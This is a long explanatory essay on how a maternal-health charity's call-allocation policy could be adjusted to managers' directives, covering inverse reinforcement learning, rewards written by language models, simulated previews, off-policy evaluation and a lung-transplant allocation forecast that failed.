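| Move calls from women who listened last week to women who did not, and only from Marathi speakers to speakers of other languages | +9% to women who did not listen last week; +16% to non-Marathi speakers | +0.5% among women who had listened in one of the last two weeks; +0.4% among non-Marathi speakers |
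| Move calls to women whose chance of resuming rises most with a call | +260% to these women | +11% |
| Move calls from highly educated women with their own phones to less educated women who use a husband's or family phone | +25% to less educated women; +54% to women without their own phone | +0.4%; +1% |

In every row, calls moved in the intended direction, and by a much larger percentage than listening did. Part of the difference arises because the percentages are of very different totals. To use invented starting figures, suppose high-risk women had been getting 20 calls a week and half of the 597 women listened in a typical week. Over ten weeks, an 18% increase in calls would be 36 extra calls, and a 0.3% increase in listening would be about 9 extra weeks of listening, or one for every four calls. That would be a respectable return, but 71 calls a week can't do much for the average listening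 of such a large group. A 0.3% change is also so small that it could plausibly be chance, and the published table gives averages without margins of error.

Another reason to read the first row carefully is that the policy obeyed the limit but may have done much less than the manager had in mind. A manager who allows up to 30 calls a week to move may expect close to 30, but with only 71 calls a week in total, an 18% increase for high-risk women can't be more than 10 or 11 calls.

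Listening improved most under the third directive, the only one with an explicit instruction to send calls where they work. The size of the change is puzzling because the old policy already ranked women partly by how well calls work, so there should have been fewer calls left to move. This may be because the index includes gains well beyond next week (Jain and colleagues set γ to 0.99), so a woman with a large immediate gain doesn't always rank high.

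None of these figures measures total listening across the programme. The old reward was designed to maximise that total, so if the predictions used with it were right, moving calls away from the women selected under it will usually reduce listening overall. The change may still be worth making, but the manager should know how much listening would be lost.

### Calls that went the other way

Jain and colleagues also tested WHIRL on the more detailed version of the problem, which tracks each woman's last three weeks. The messages repeat some of their content, so a woman who listens now and then may hear most of it, and the aim becomes to prevent long gaps. They wrote each history as three digits, using 1 for a week when she listened and 0 for a week when she didn't, with the most recent week last. For example, 110 means that she listened for two weeks and then missed one. The directive was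 to move all calls from women with the histories 111, 101, 110, 011 and 001 to women with 000, 100 and 010.

Most of the results were as intended. Women spent less time in 000 and 111, and more time in the conditions in between. Less time in 111 was acceptable because nobody needed to listen every week. But calls to women in 110 went up. Jain and colleagues describe this as a side effect that the command did not specify, but that description is too generous, since 110 was on the list of conditions that calls were supposed to move away from.

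They offer a likely explanation. A woman in 110 who misses another message moves to 100, and if she misses one more, she moves to 000. The directive asked for calls to women in 100, and WHIRL can produce those calls only by making 100 a bad condition to be in. Because the policy takes future conditions into account, this also creates a reason to call women who are about to enter 100.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the manager gave the directive. If the aim was to keep women from ceasing to listen, calling them one week earlier does that well, perhaps better than the directive would have. But if the manager wanted callers to leave women alone after a single missed message, for example because such calls annoy them, the new policy has made things worse. WHIRL's rewards depend only on a woman's condition, so they can make it good or bad to be in 110 but cannot express "do not call women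 in 110". A manager who needs a firm limit like this would do better to have it written into the policy as a separate rule, like the existing one that skips women who have not listened for six weeks.

### The predictions that WHIRL takes as given

WHIRL treats the transition probabilities as known, but they are estimates, and the estimates of a call's effect are based on little data. Most of the women got no call in the ten weeks of records, so the predicted effect of a call on one woman comes largely from what happened to others with similar listening patterns.

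A manager who reviews only the reward can miss changes in who gets calls, because the allocation also depends on the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of training the prediction model, using past ARMMAN data and the standard reward for listening. The first aimed for accurate predictions. The second, decision-focused learning, aimed for predictions that lead to good choices of whom to call, even if they are a little less accurate. Of the women chosen for calls, 13% had already given birth under the first method, compared with 2.8% under decision-focused learning. In their review of the SAHELI project, Verma and colleagues describe a later field trial with 3,000 women in each group, in which the first method prevented 10% of the decline in listening and decision-focused learning prevented 31%.

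A reward that WHIRL has learned under one set of predictions can also set the wrong priorities under another. Bhavna's reward had to be 1.3 times Chhaya's to make up for the smaller predicted effect of calling her. Suppose new data show that a call raises Bhavna's chance of listening by 40 points, twice the earlier estimate. With the old correction in place, her index is 1.44, double Chhaya's, so Bhavna gets calls first even though the manager wanted the two ranked equally. Rawat and Rust explain that, in general, two rewards that lead to identical behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can lead to different behaviour under another. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) notes that in the worst cases, a change of environment amplifies even small errors in the inferred reward.

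ARMMAN would probably have to relearn the rewards whenever it updated its predictions. With decision-focused learning, the predictions also depend on the reward, because they are trained to work well for a particular one. Predictions tuned to R(s) = s may not suit the reward that WHIRL produces.

The assumption that the examples come from a soft Whittle policy raises a further problem. Jain and colleagues defend soft selection partly by arguing that human planners are not perfectly rational either, but no human planner made the edited records. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that even a very mild mismatch between the assumed and actual source of the behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. If ARMMAN used the rewards only to choose the next ten weeks of calls for the same women, such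 errors might do no harm, since the manager can check where the calls go. But it would be a mistake to treat the rewards as a record of how much ARMMAN values each woman's listening, or to copy them to another programme.

### When the directive is wrong

WHIRL treats the edited records as the work of an expert. Its score measures only how well the rewards fit those records, not whether the records are a good example. If a manager mixed up the groups and asked for calls to move from high-risk to low-risk women, WHIRL would learn that just as readily.

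Misreading the tables is a more likely source of error. If a manager mistook a random shortfall in a small language group for unfairness, the new policy would favour that group over women who may have needed the calls more.

A reasonable directive can also have effects that nobody considered. If high-risk women are less likely to speak Marathi than low-risk women, reallocating calls by risk also changes how they are distributed by language. Unintended shifts are changes in who benefits among groups that the directive did not mention. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Balancing Act* that, in restless bandits generally, adjusting the reward to suit one preference can affect different parts of the population very differently.

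The procedure also uses input from only one person, and Jain and colleagues don't say what should happen if two managers in the same programme disagree. ARMMAN could feed WHIRL edited records from both, but the resulting compromise would depend on how many copies each manager's directive had produced, which is a poor way to settle a disagreement about who should get help.

Jain and colleagues rely on the what-if preview to catch wrong directives. The preview should catch a slip such as swapping the groups, because it would show calls moving the wrong way. It is less likely to catch a mistaken belief, because a manager who wrongly thinks a language group is missing out will see its calls go up, as requested, and have no new reason to doubt the directive. A colleague who had no part in writing the directive would be more likely to ask whether the group needed the extra calls.

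## Instructions in plain language: rewards written by language models

Before WHIRL can run, somebody has to turn the manager's sentence into two functions in code. Language models can write code from a typed sentence, so researchers have tried using one to write the reward function. Behari and colleagues worked with ARMMAN to develop the Decision-Language Model (DLM), which they describe as the first such system for a restless bandit in public health. They tested it only in simulation.

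### How the Decision-Language Model works

A manager types a goal, such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on those who speak Hindi." The software adds a numbered list of the traits recorded for each woman and some instructions on formatting, and sends everything to a language model. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The language model writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of Python.
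2. The software trains a calling policy on each candidate and simulates the results.
3. For each policy, it compiles a table of every group's share of all the weeks of listening, by age, income, education, language and so on.
4. The language model gets the goal and both tables, and names the better candidate.
5. The software puts the winner into the next request as an example, and the loop runs once more.

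A candidate reward that favours Hindi speakers might be 0.1 × s + 2 × s × (speaks Hindi), where s is 1 if the woman listened that week. A week of listening then earns 2.1 for a Hindi speaker and 0.1 for anyone else.

In the loop that Jain and colleagues designed, the service call manager reads the tables. In DLM the language model reads them, and a person only has to type the goal. Behari and colleagues want health experts involved in any real deployment to monitor the tables, intervene on proposed policies and clear up unclear goals. This is weaker than sign-off, because a monitored policy goes ahead without waiting for a busy expert to approve it.

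### Scores on sixteen goals

Behari and colleagues wrote 16 goals of this kind and, for each, the reward function they considered correct. They withheld these reference rewards from the language model, Google's Gemini Pro. To simulate the women, they estimated transition probabilities from seven weeks of ARMMAN records on 7,668 mothers. They ran the simulation 200 times for each goal, each time with a random sample of 48 women.

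They scored each policy by its mean normalised reward:

(R − R_random) ÷ (R_reference − R_random)

R is what the policy earns under the reference reward, R_random is what random calls earn, and R_reference is what a policy trained on that reward earns. Random calls therefore score 0 and the reference policy scores 1. If random calls earned 200 points and the reference policy earned 240, a policy that earned 237 would score about 0.93.

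| Policy | Mean normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Old reward, R(s) = s | 0.57 |
| DLM, first attempt only | 0.87 |
| DLM, after comparing tables ("reflection") | 0.93 |

The per-goal figures in the appendix average slightly lower, at 0.85 and 0.92 for the two versions of DLM. Reflection significantly improved the score on 8 of the 16 goals, but sometimes lowered it. For the goal of favouring both the youngest and the oldest women, the average fell from 1.00 on the first attempts to 0.92 on the later ones.

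These good scores measure agreement with the researchers' own reading of each goal, and some of those readings are odd. All 16 goals ask for a slight preference, but in the reference rewards a week of listening is worth 2.1 for a favoured woman and 0.1 for anyone else, a factor of 21. One of DLM's published rewards for the goal about older women used a factor of 1.2, which seems closer to what "slightly" means. The reference reward for "the oldest" favours women aged 51 to 60, who are rarely pregnant. The one for women who work "early in the morning and late at night" favours those who want calls between 8:30 and 10:30 am or between 12:30 and 3:30 pm.

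The published sample of the instructions to Gemini also contains a worked example that uses the same weights as the reference rewards, 0.1 and 2. This may have raised the scores a little, since the model could get the weights right by copying them.

### A goal with several meanings

One goal asked the model to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" that could mark a woman as at risk, and to give such women slight preference. Behari and colleagues label this goal "technically challenged". Their reference reward favours women whose phone belongs to the husband or the family. In a published run, Gemini wrote two candidates that look reasonable at a glance:

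- A: 0.1 × s + 2 × s × (aged 31–50, and either aged 51–60 or using a husband's or family phone)
- B: s × (5 if aged 10–20, plus 4 if aged 21–30, plus 3 if she speaks Gujarati, plus 2 if the phone is the family's, plus 1)

The table below works out what a week of listening earns under each, for women who don't speak Gujarati.

| Woman | Reference | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 19, own phone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 |
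| Aged 25, husband's phone | 2.1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Aged 35, husband's phone | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Aged 35, own phone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Candidate A helps some of the intended women but not the younger ones. Gemini chose Candidate B, which mostly rewards being young and gives no weight to whether the phone belongs to the husband.

The choice was reasonable given what the tables contained. Women without their own phone accounted for 65.3% of the listening under A and 66.2% under B, so anyone using that figure would also have picked B. This is a problem for the plan to have health experts monitor these tables, because an expert would have had no reason to object. *RDA* (2026), a paper on using AI to design rewards for robots, describes the general problem that when different failures produce similar scores, the system cannot tell them apart or work out what to fix. *The Observability Gap* (2026) finds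 a version of this problem among human reviewers of AI-written code, who can judge a program's output correctly but cannot see what is wrong inside it. An expert would be more likely to notice a problem using the small table of four women above, which explains the code in terms of people.

The overall score would not have revealed the problem either. On this goal, only about 6% of the traits in DLM's rewards, on average, matched the reference, yet the mean normalised reward was 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have found other traits that correlate with phone ownership. A substitute that works in one set of records can fail in another district.

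They conclude that a goal this ambiguous may need more human input. The phrase could reasonably cover women who can't read, who can only talk in the evening, or who live in villages with poor reception, and the records don't show which ARMMAN would have meant.

### Choosing among candidates by a stated rule

Many instructions name two groups. A manager might ask for priority for both low-income mothers and older mothers. Each call can go to only one woman, so unless the groups overlap completely, somebody has to decide how to divide the gains between them. DLM leaves this decision to the language model. *Balancing Act* (Verma and colleagues, revised October 2025) shows that the model's choices were erratic. It sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes picked a reward when another candidate would have been better for both.

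Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model (SCLM), uses the language model to write candidates but takes the final choice away from it. The generator works much like DLM and produces 20 candidates, four in each of five rounds. A separate program then scores every candidate on every goal, usually by simulation, and combines the scores with a rule that the user has picked in advance. There are three main rules:

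- The sum rule picks the candidate with the highest total score.
- The product rule multiplies the scores, which penalises a candidate that leaves one goal near zero.
- The minimum rule looks only at each candidate's worst score and picks the candidate whose worst score is highest.

The rules can disagree. Take three candidates with these invented gains in listening, compared with the old policy:

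| Candidate | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20% | +2% | **22** | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | +13% | +6% | 19 | **78** | 6 |
| 3 | +8% | +8% | 16 | 64 | **8** |

The sum rule selects candidate 1, the product rule candidate 2 and the minimum rule candidate 3. All three are valid choices. A manager who chooses the minimum rule gives up 12 points of gain for low-income mothers so that older mothers gain 6 more, and can explain that trade-off if asked.

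A user who picks the product rule needs to know whether the program multiplies levels of listening or gains. If it multiplies levels, with the old policy set at 100, candidate 1 gets 120 × 102 = 12,240 and beats candidate 2, which gets 113 × 106 = 11,978. The rule then behaves much like the sum, which may be why Verma and colleagues found that the two gave similar results. If it multiplies gains, a candidate that harmed both groups could win, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

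The scores are estimates, but Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much errors in them can worsen the choice. If every estimated score lies between α times and 1/α times the true one, the chosen candidate is at least α² times as good as the best, by whichever rule is in use. With α = 0.9, it is at least 81% as good. The proof covers noisy scores but doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing, which can happen here because the simulator measures each goal with a reward that the language model wrote for it.

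To test the system, Verma and colleagues simulated 2,100 women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They took the women's traits and their behaviour without calls from ARMMAN's 2022 records. Because the records of real calls are sparse, they invented the effects of a call and made them depend on age, income and education. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about the method of choosing rewards than about what would happen to real mothers.

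The test used 12 instructions, each naming two groups. The version of DLM run for comparison raised the two groups' listening by a combined 6.2% (the sum of the two changes), but the group that did worse lost 5.3%. So a manager who asked to prioritise both groups would typically have left one of them worse off than before. With the sum rule, SCLM's combined gain was 21.5%, and the group that did worse gained 2.2%. The minimum rule gave a combined gain of 11.5% and did no better for that group, at 2.1%. When a language model did the scoring instead of the simulator, the combined gain under the sum rule fell to 8.7%.

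All these figures take "low" and "high" to mean the most extreme band of each trait. Verma and colleagues also tried wider readings and report very similar trends, which is true of how the methods rank. But the gains themselves shrink and then disappear:

| Meaning of "low" or "high" | Combined change, SCLM with sum rule |
|---|---|
| Most extreme band | +21.5% |
| Two most extreme bands | +10.6% |
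| Three most extreme bands | −3.4% |

The three lowest income bands cover families earning up to 15,000 rupees a month. A manager who meant all of these families by "low income" could have approved a policy that helped them less, on average, than the old one. The likely reason is that some of the extra calls to the poorest women would otherwise have gone to women with slightly higher incomes.

### Measuring shifts that nobody asked for

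In one simulated case, DLM followed an instruction to prioritise low-income women, and listening fell among highly educated women, whom the instruction didn't mention. To measure unintended shifts like this one, Verma and colleagues use the earth mover's distance. Picture each group's share of the listening as a pile of earth. The distance between the old policy and the new one is the least work needed to turn the old piles into the new ones, where work is the amount of earth times how far it has to travel. For ordered bands one step apart,

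distance = Σ_k |F_new(k) − F_old(k)|,

where F(k) is the share of listening in band k and all the bands below it.

Suppose women with little, some and much schooling account for 40%, 35% and 25% of the listening under the old policy, and 45%, 35% and 20% under the new one. Five percentage points of listening have moved down two bands, from much schooling to little, so the distance is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. If they had come from the middle band instead, they would have moved only one band, and the distance would be 0.05.

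SCLM can treat a small distance as one more goal. For each trait that the manager didn't mention, the software adds the goal of leaving its distribution alone, and the selection rule weighs this against the others. Verma and colleagues compared this with simply asking DLM, in the prompt, to keep shifts small:

| Method | Combined change for the named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| DLM, priorities only | +6.8% | 0.302 |
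| DLM, also asked to limit shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| SCLM, priorities only | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| SCLM, also scoring shifts | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Putting the fairness request in the prompt eliminated the gain for the named groups and reduced the shift only slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Scoring the shift reduced it by more than two thirds, and the named groups' gain rose, which is surprising because an extra requirement normally makes the other results worse. The selector uses its own estimated scores, which differ from the measure in the table, so the additional goals may have steered it away from a few bad choices. A newer language model might well follow the fairness request better than Gemini Pro did, but the shift can be calculated with simple arithmetic, so a programme has little reason to leave it to a language model's judgement.

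A low distance means that the new policy resembles the old one on the traits that the manager didn't mention. Whether this is fair depends on whether the old policy was fair, and ARMMAN's staff thought theirs was not. The measure also treats shifts towards and away from women with little schooling the same. This matters when traits are correlated, as poverty and little schooling tend to be. A selector that tries to hold schooling constant may favour the better-educated among the poor, and Bhavna, who is disadvantaged in several ways, could lose the call that the directive was supposed to get her. A manager should check the direction of each shift before asking the software to suppress it.

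Setting priorities also reduced total listening in the same tests, by 6.2% under DLM and 5.4% under SCLM. The loss was 3.9% when SCLM also scored total listening as a goal. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) propose protecting the total more directly by keeping the programme's original reward and letting the language model write only a bonus added to it. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing which clinics to upgrade. Its method, developed with the country's health ministry, treats population coverage and following experts' written advice as separate objectives.

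### A smaller model and its teacher

DLM and SCLM send their requests to a large commercial model and run many simulations for each instruction. A charity may not be able to afford that, or may not want details of its work to leave its own computers. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* therefore trains a small open model, Phi-3 Mini, to write rewards in one go. The model learns from pairs of candidate rewards, each with a judgement about which fits the instruction better.

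Such judgements are unreliable, because it is hard to tell from a line of code who will get calls. The training method, DPO-PRO, allows for this. Let q be the estimated probability that the first reward of a pair is the better one. When the model already leans towards that reward, the method replaces q with a more cautious figure:

q − √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

The user sets the amount of caution with ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.7 falls to about 0.56, so the model learns little from that pair. A probability of 0.9 falls only to about 0.81, and a probability of 1 does not change.

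In simulation, the best version trained without added noise earned 95% of what DLM earned with the newer Gemini 2.0, compared with 90% for standard training. It also wrote a reward in the same short time however many women were in the programme, while DLM took longer with more women.

No health worker supplied any of the preferences. Human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o mini, judge 9,500 pairs covering 190 instructions. They asked it about each pair ten times and took q from how often it gave the same answer. This measures the judge's inconsistency but misses any misunderstanding it repeats. If GPT-4o mini takes "young mothers" to include women with little schooling all ten times, q is 1 and the caution disappears. In a similar published example, the DPO-PRO model was asked to prefer young and elderly women but also added a bonus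 for low education.

### What better models can fix

Gemini Pro and GPT-4o mini are well behind the models of late 2026, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what a language model can do today. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward that comes from a verbal instruction has to compile, run and reflect what the person meant. It is useful to sort the mistakes by which of these requirements the reward fails.

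Software can check the first two requirements. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) found that even recent models' first attempts often had syntax errors or referred to nonexistent variables. Its remedy was to generate several candidates and discard the invalid ones.

Such a filter would miss other errors. In a sample from Verma and colleagues, the instruction is to focus on young mothers, but the model's answer rewards feature 7, which the list printed above it defines as having finished sixth to ninth grade. (In DLM's list, feature 7 was being aged 10 to 20, so this may be a mix-up in preparing the sample.) The code would run but send calls to the wrong women. A stronger model should rarely make this mistake, and a manager could catch it with a program that translates each feature number back into words.

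Some rewards run and have no effect at all. *Generative AI for Social Impact* (2026), which describes a system for turning staff's spoken or typed requests into changes to an allocation policy, gives this example:

reward = engaged + 3 × (lowest or second-lowest education)

This reward gives less educated women an extra 3 whether they listen or not, so their Whittle indices would not change. The same women would get calls as before, even though the reward looks like a strong preference for less educated women. The DPO-PRO reward for young and elderly women has the same form, as does the bonus in Xiong and Tambe's formula. These may all be shorthand for a bonus that applies only when the woman listens. A programme can test for the problem by comparing the call lists before and after the change.

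The third requirement is harder, because the instruction may not contain the answer. The model should then ask, but recent models have done so inconsistently. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have replaced all three, but the problem remains. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026) warns that research agents given a vague question may answer a different one, usually without mentioning that anything was missing. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tested agents on maintaining computer systems, agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instructions left the target unclear. "At-risk beneficiaries" is unclear in the same way.

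A programme could have the software ask the manager a question whenever the candidates differ. Candidates A and B, for example, disagreed enough about age to warrant one. But this fails when all the candidates share a misreading. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested the approach on programming tasks and found that between 11% and 49.7% of the tasks got a wrong solution without triggering a question. Some of the questions that were triggered concerned minor differences between candidates that were all wrong for another reason.

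Answers to good questions help. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that supplying a missing goal or clarifying an unclear one would raise agents' task completion rate by about 15 percentage points. Clarifying a constraint would improve compliance with it by only 4.5 points, which is another reason to write firm limits into the policy as separate rules.

Some of the ambiguity comes from missing background that a model could look up. ARMMAN's risk score already counts a husband's or family phone as a disadvantage, and a capable model given that definition would probably have read "technical challenges in reaching the phone" as the researchers did. But a model can't look up what the manager hasn't decided, such as whether a slight preference means 1.2 times or 21 times, or whether the cutoff for low income is 5,000 rupees or 15,000. A better model can set out the options and show whom each would serve,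 but someone at ARMMAN has to choose. They need to choose only once for each term if they write the definition down and include it with every later instruction.

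## Forecasting the effects before approval

The manager has to judge the new reward function by the what-if preview, whether WHIRL or a language model wrote the function. Jain and colleagues also rely on the preview as the safeguard against mistaken directives, so it matters a good deal how far a manager can trust the preview.

### Making a preview

The simulation needs a list of women, their transition probabilities and the two policies to compare. With ARMMAN's 2,127 women and 71 calls a week, it works roughly like this:

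1. The software selects 71 women under the old reward and gives them calls.
2. It decides at random whether each woman listens the following week, using her transition probabilities. If Bhavna has lapsed and gets a call, her chance is 25%, so the software in effect rolls a hundred-sided die and counts her as listening on 25 or less.
3. It repeats this for ten weeks and counts the calls and the weeks of listening in each group.
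4. It runs the ten weeks 60 times and averages the counts.
5. It does all of this again under the new reward.

The manager then gets two charts, which show how much the calls and the listening in each risk group would change.

Sixty runs are enough to cancel out most of the random variation. But every run uses the same transition probabilities, so an error in them affects all 60 runs in the same way, and running the simulation 6,000 times would not correct it.

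### Errors that the policy and the preview share

The estimates are weakest on the effect of a call, because so few women got one. At least 1,417 of the 2,127 women had no call in the ten weeks of records, and more than 80% had none in ARMMAN's larger field studies, according to *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023). The researchers estimated each uncalled woman's response to a call as the average response of called women who behaved like her in weeks without calls.

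This assumes that women who lapse in the same way respond to a call in the same way. One woman may miss messages because she has forgotten that she enrolled, and another because her husband takes the phone to work. Their records could look identical, but a call might bring back only the first.

The preview is too optimistic because it uses the same estimates to choose the women and to predict how much the calls will help. Suppose 1,000 women have lapsed, and a call would raise each woman's chance of listening by 20 percentage points. The estimates put the gain at 30 points for a quarter of the women, 20 for half of them and 10 for the rest. If the policy calls 71 women from the group with the highest estimates, the preview forecasts 71 × 0.30, or about 21 extra listeners, but the real number would be about 14. Choosing 71 women by lottery would also produce about 14, so the advantage the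 preview reports over a lottery doesn't exist.

ARMMAN's old policy picked women for their estimated gains, so it would select more women whose gains were overestimated than the new policy, which picks mainly by risk score. The preview will therefore tend to exaggerate how much listening the programme would lose by switching.

One remedy is to build the policy from half of the women's records and preview it on the other half. With 710 calls, that leaves about 355 for each purpose, which makes both sets of estimates noisier.

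### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would have performed. Zhao describes three main methods, which are prone to different errors, so comparing their estimates provides some check on each.

Importance weighting uses what really happened to people and makes no model of their behaviour. It gives more weight to the records that the new policy would have produced more often:

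weight = chance of the recorded action under the new policy ÷ its chance under the old policy

Take 100 lapsed women in one group. The old policy called each of them with a probability of 5%, and the new one would call each with a probability of 52.5%. Five women got a call, so each of their records has a weight of 0.525 ÷ 0.05 = 10.5. The other 95 records each have a weight of 0.475 ÷ 0.95 = 0.5. If 3 of the 5 called women listened the following week, and 19 of the 95 others did, the estimated share of listeners under the new policy is

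(3 × 10.5 + 19 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 41%.

This looks like an estimate from 100 women, but more than half of the total weight rests on five of them. If one more of the five had listened, the answer would have been 51.5%. The effective sample size measures the problem:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 100, and their squares add up to 95 × 0.25 + 5 × 110.25 = 575. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000 ÷ 575, or about 17, so the 100 records give about as much information as 17 records made under the new policy.

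Longer forecasts are much worse, because the basic method multiplies the weights from week to week. If the two probabilities stayed the same for ten weeks, ARMMAN would need the histories of about 40 million women to learn as much as it would from one history made under the new policy. Other methods lose less information over long periods, but Verma and colleagues still describe off-policy evaluation with limited data as often unstable.

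A more basic obstacle for ARMMAN is that a strict Whittle policy calls only the women at the top of the ranking. If Bhavna's rank gave her no chance of a call, calculating her weight would require dividing by zero, and there would be no record of how a call affects a woman in her position. The method therefore fails for the women the manager wants to move calls to. ARMMAN could fix this for future evaluations by choosing a few of the 71 names at random each week.

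The second method, a model-based estimate, predicts the results from estimated behaviour. The what-if preview is one such estimate. This method is steadier than importance weighting and can produce an answer for women whom nobody has called, but that answer is only as accurate as the model.

Doubly robust estimation starts with the model's forecast and uses the weighted records to correct it:

estimate = model's forecast + average of [weight × (what happened − what the model predicted)]

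Suppose the model gives the women in the example a 70% chance of listening after a call and a 20% chance without one. Its forecast for the new policy is 0.525 × 70% + 0.475 × 20%, or about 46%. The model was right about the uncalled women, but it predicted 3.5 listeners among the five called women and there were 3. Multiplying the shortfall of 0.5 by their weight of 10.5 and averaging over the 100 women lowers the forecast by about 5 points, to 41%. This happens to equal the importance-weighted answer because the model made the same prediction for every called woman. When a model predicts the differences between women well, the corrections are smaller and the estimate is steadier.

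The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the model or the call probabilities are right. Zhao warns against relying on agreement between the methods, since they share assumptions. They all assume, for example, that the records contain whatever influenced both the choice of action and the result. This assumption often fails in hospitals, where doctors treat the sickest patients differently for reasons they don't write down. It is more likely to hold for ARMMAN, because software chose the women from recorded data. But some of the women chosen aren't reached, and an evaluation that counts unanswered calls as calls will underestimate the effect of a conversation.

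### Better predictions and worse decisions

A manager may reasonably ask how accurate the predictions behind a preview are. The answer can be misleading. Verma and colleagues compared three field studies of ARMMAN's system, each with a prediction model trained on an earlier study:

| | April 2021 | January 2022 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the study | 23,000 | 44,000 | 15,000 |
| Average error in transition probabilities | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.345 |
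| Error in ranking the top 200 women | 0.436 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| Ranking error expected from a random list | 0.495 | 0.497 | 0.493 |
| Effect of the calls on lapses | about 30% fewer | not significant | not significant |

The May 2022 model made the most accurate predictions, but the calls it led to had no significant effect. The calls based on the less accurate April 2021 model worked best.

This can happen because the policy uses only the women's ranking. Asha's actual gain from a call is 40 points and Bhavna's is 20. A model that predicts 25 and 5 is wrong by 15 points for each woman but ranks them correctly. A model that predicts 29 and 31 is wrong by only 11 points for each but ranks Bhavna first, so the policy gives her the call, which is the wrong choice if the aim is to gain the most listening.

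Verma and colleagues therefore propose measuring ranking errors. They take the 200 women whom the model ranked highest, compare each woman's place with her place in a ranking based on what they later observed, and divide the average difference by the total number of women ranked. In a ranking of 10,000 women, an error of 0.436 means that the top 200 were out of place by 4,360 positions on average. That error was clearly better than random in April 2021, but in the other two studies the ranking was barely distinguishable from a random one.

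The order of the three ranking errors matches the order of the three results, but with only three studies this would happen by chance one time in six. The observed ranking is also partly an estimate, because many of the women never got a call and its effect on them had to be inferred. The finding is stronger evidence against relying on average accuracy than for using ranking error instead. The worry for a manager is that a preview would probably have forecast a benefit in all three studies, because it would have been calculated as if each model's predictions were true.

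### A forecast that met reality

Nobody has used the policy that Jain and colleagues previewed, so their preview can't yet be compared with real results. Organ transplantation offers a comparison, since committees there approve allocation rules after reviewing simulated results for each group of patients. These rules are statistical formulas with weights chosen by people, not policies learned by an AI system. But the approval step is much the same, and the forecasts can fail in similar ways.

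In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for offering donated lungs. Until March 2023, it offered them first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor. Patients with the donor's blood type generally came before those with a different but compatible type. The new system, continuous distribution, replaced both orderings with a score out of 100 for each patient. Expected survival without a transplant and expected survival after one count for up to 25 points each. Being a child counts for 20, ease of transport for up to 10 and having donated part of a lung for 5. The last 15 points are for patients who are hard to match, with up to 5 each for blood type, height and immune sensitivity.

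Patients with type O blood can take only type O lungs, which patients of every other blood type can also take. Once those other patients can compete for type O lungs on equal terms, type O patients are likely to get fewer. The 5 points available for blood type were supposed to compensate for this, but OPTN used a steep curve that gave type O patients only 0.455 points and type A patients 0.0455.

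The lung committee had a detailed preview. In 2021 Wey, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant*, ran the existing rule and six versions of the new one ten times each, using patients from 2018 and 2019. Their 128-page report broke down the results by about a dozen characteristics. For the version that OPTN later adopted, it gave these transplant rates:

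| Blood type | Transplants per patient-year of waiting, old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| O | 1.54 | 1.85 |
| A | 2.05 | 1.38 |
| B | 1.84 | 1.43 |
| AB | 2.52 | 1.62 |

In the forecast, the share of transplants going to type O patients rose from 45.6% to 51.1%, and deaths among type O patients on the waiting list fell from 237 to 119. Across the ten runs, the type O rate was never below 1.81 under the new rule and never above 1.57 under the old rule. Wey and colleagues warned against reading such ranges as confidence intervals, because every run used the same patients and donors.

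The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because the forecast suggested that type O patients would gain anyway, and extra points might be unfair to everyone else. It did add transplants by blood type to the monitoring list.

### What monitoring found

The new rule took effect on 9 March 2023. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports the figures the committee received in July for the first three months. Transplants for type O patients had fallen to 276, from 308 in the previous three months, while transplants for every other blood type had risen. Type O patients' share of transplants had dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%, though they were still about half of the people waiting. The proportion of type O lungs that went to type O patients had fallen from 86.3% to 67.5%. Type O patients were also waiting longer and were sicker than others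 by the time they got a transplant.

The analysts who had made the forecast then found the mistake. Their simulation let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the forecast type O transplants were medically impossible. The real allocation software screened out incompatible donors. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) had reported the same gain for type O patients, and the journal that published it issued a correction in 2024.

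A simple calculation in 2021 could have cast doubt on the forecast that type O patients would get 51.1% of the transplants. Of the 2,751 lung donors in 2019, 1,375 (50%) had type O blood. Type O patients would therefore have needed practically every type O lung and a few more, under a rule that had just opened those lungs to more competition. Single-lung transplants and year-to-year changes make the calculation approximate, but the forecast was odd enough to justify asking where the lungs would come from. OPTN used the same donor figures to set the blood-type points.

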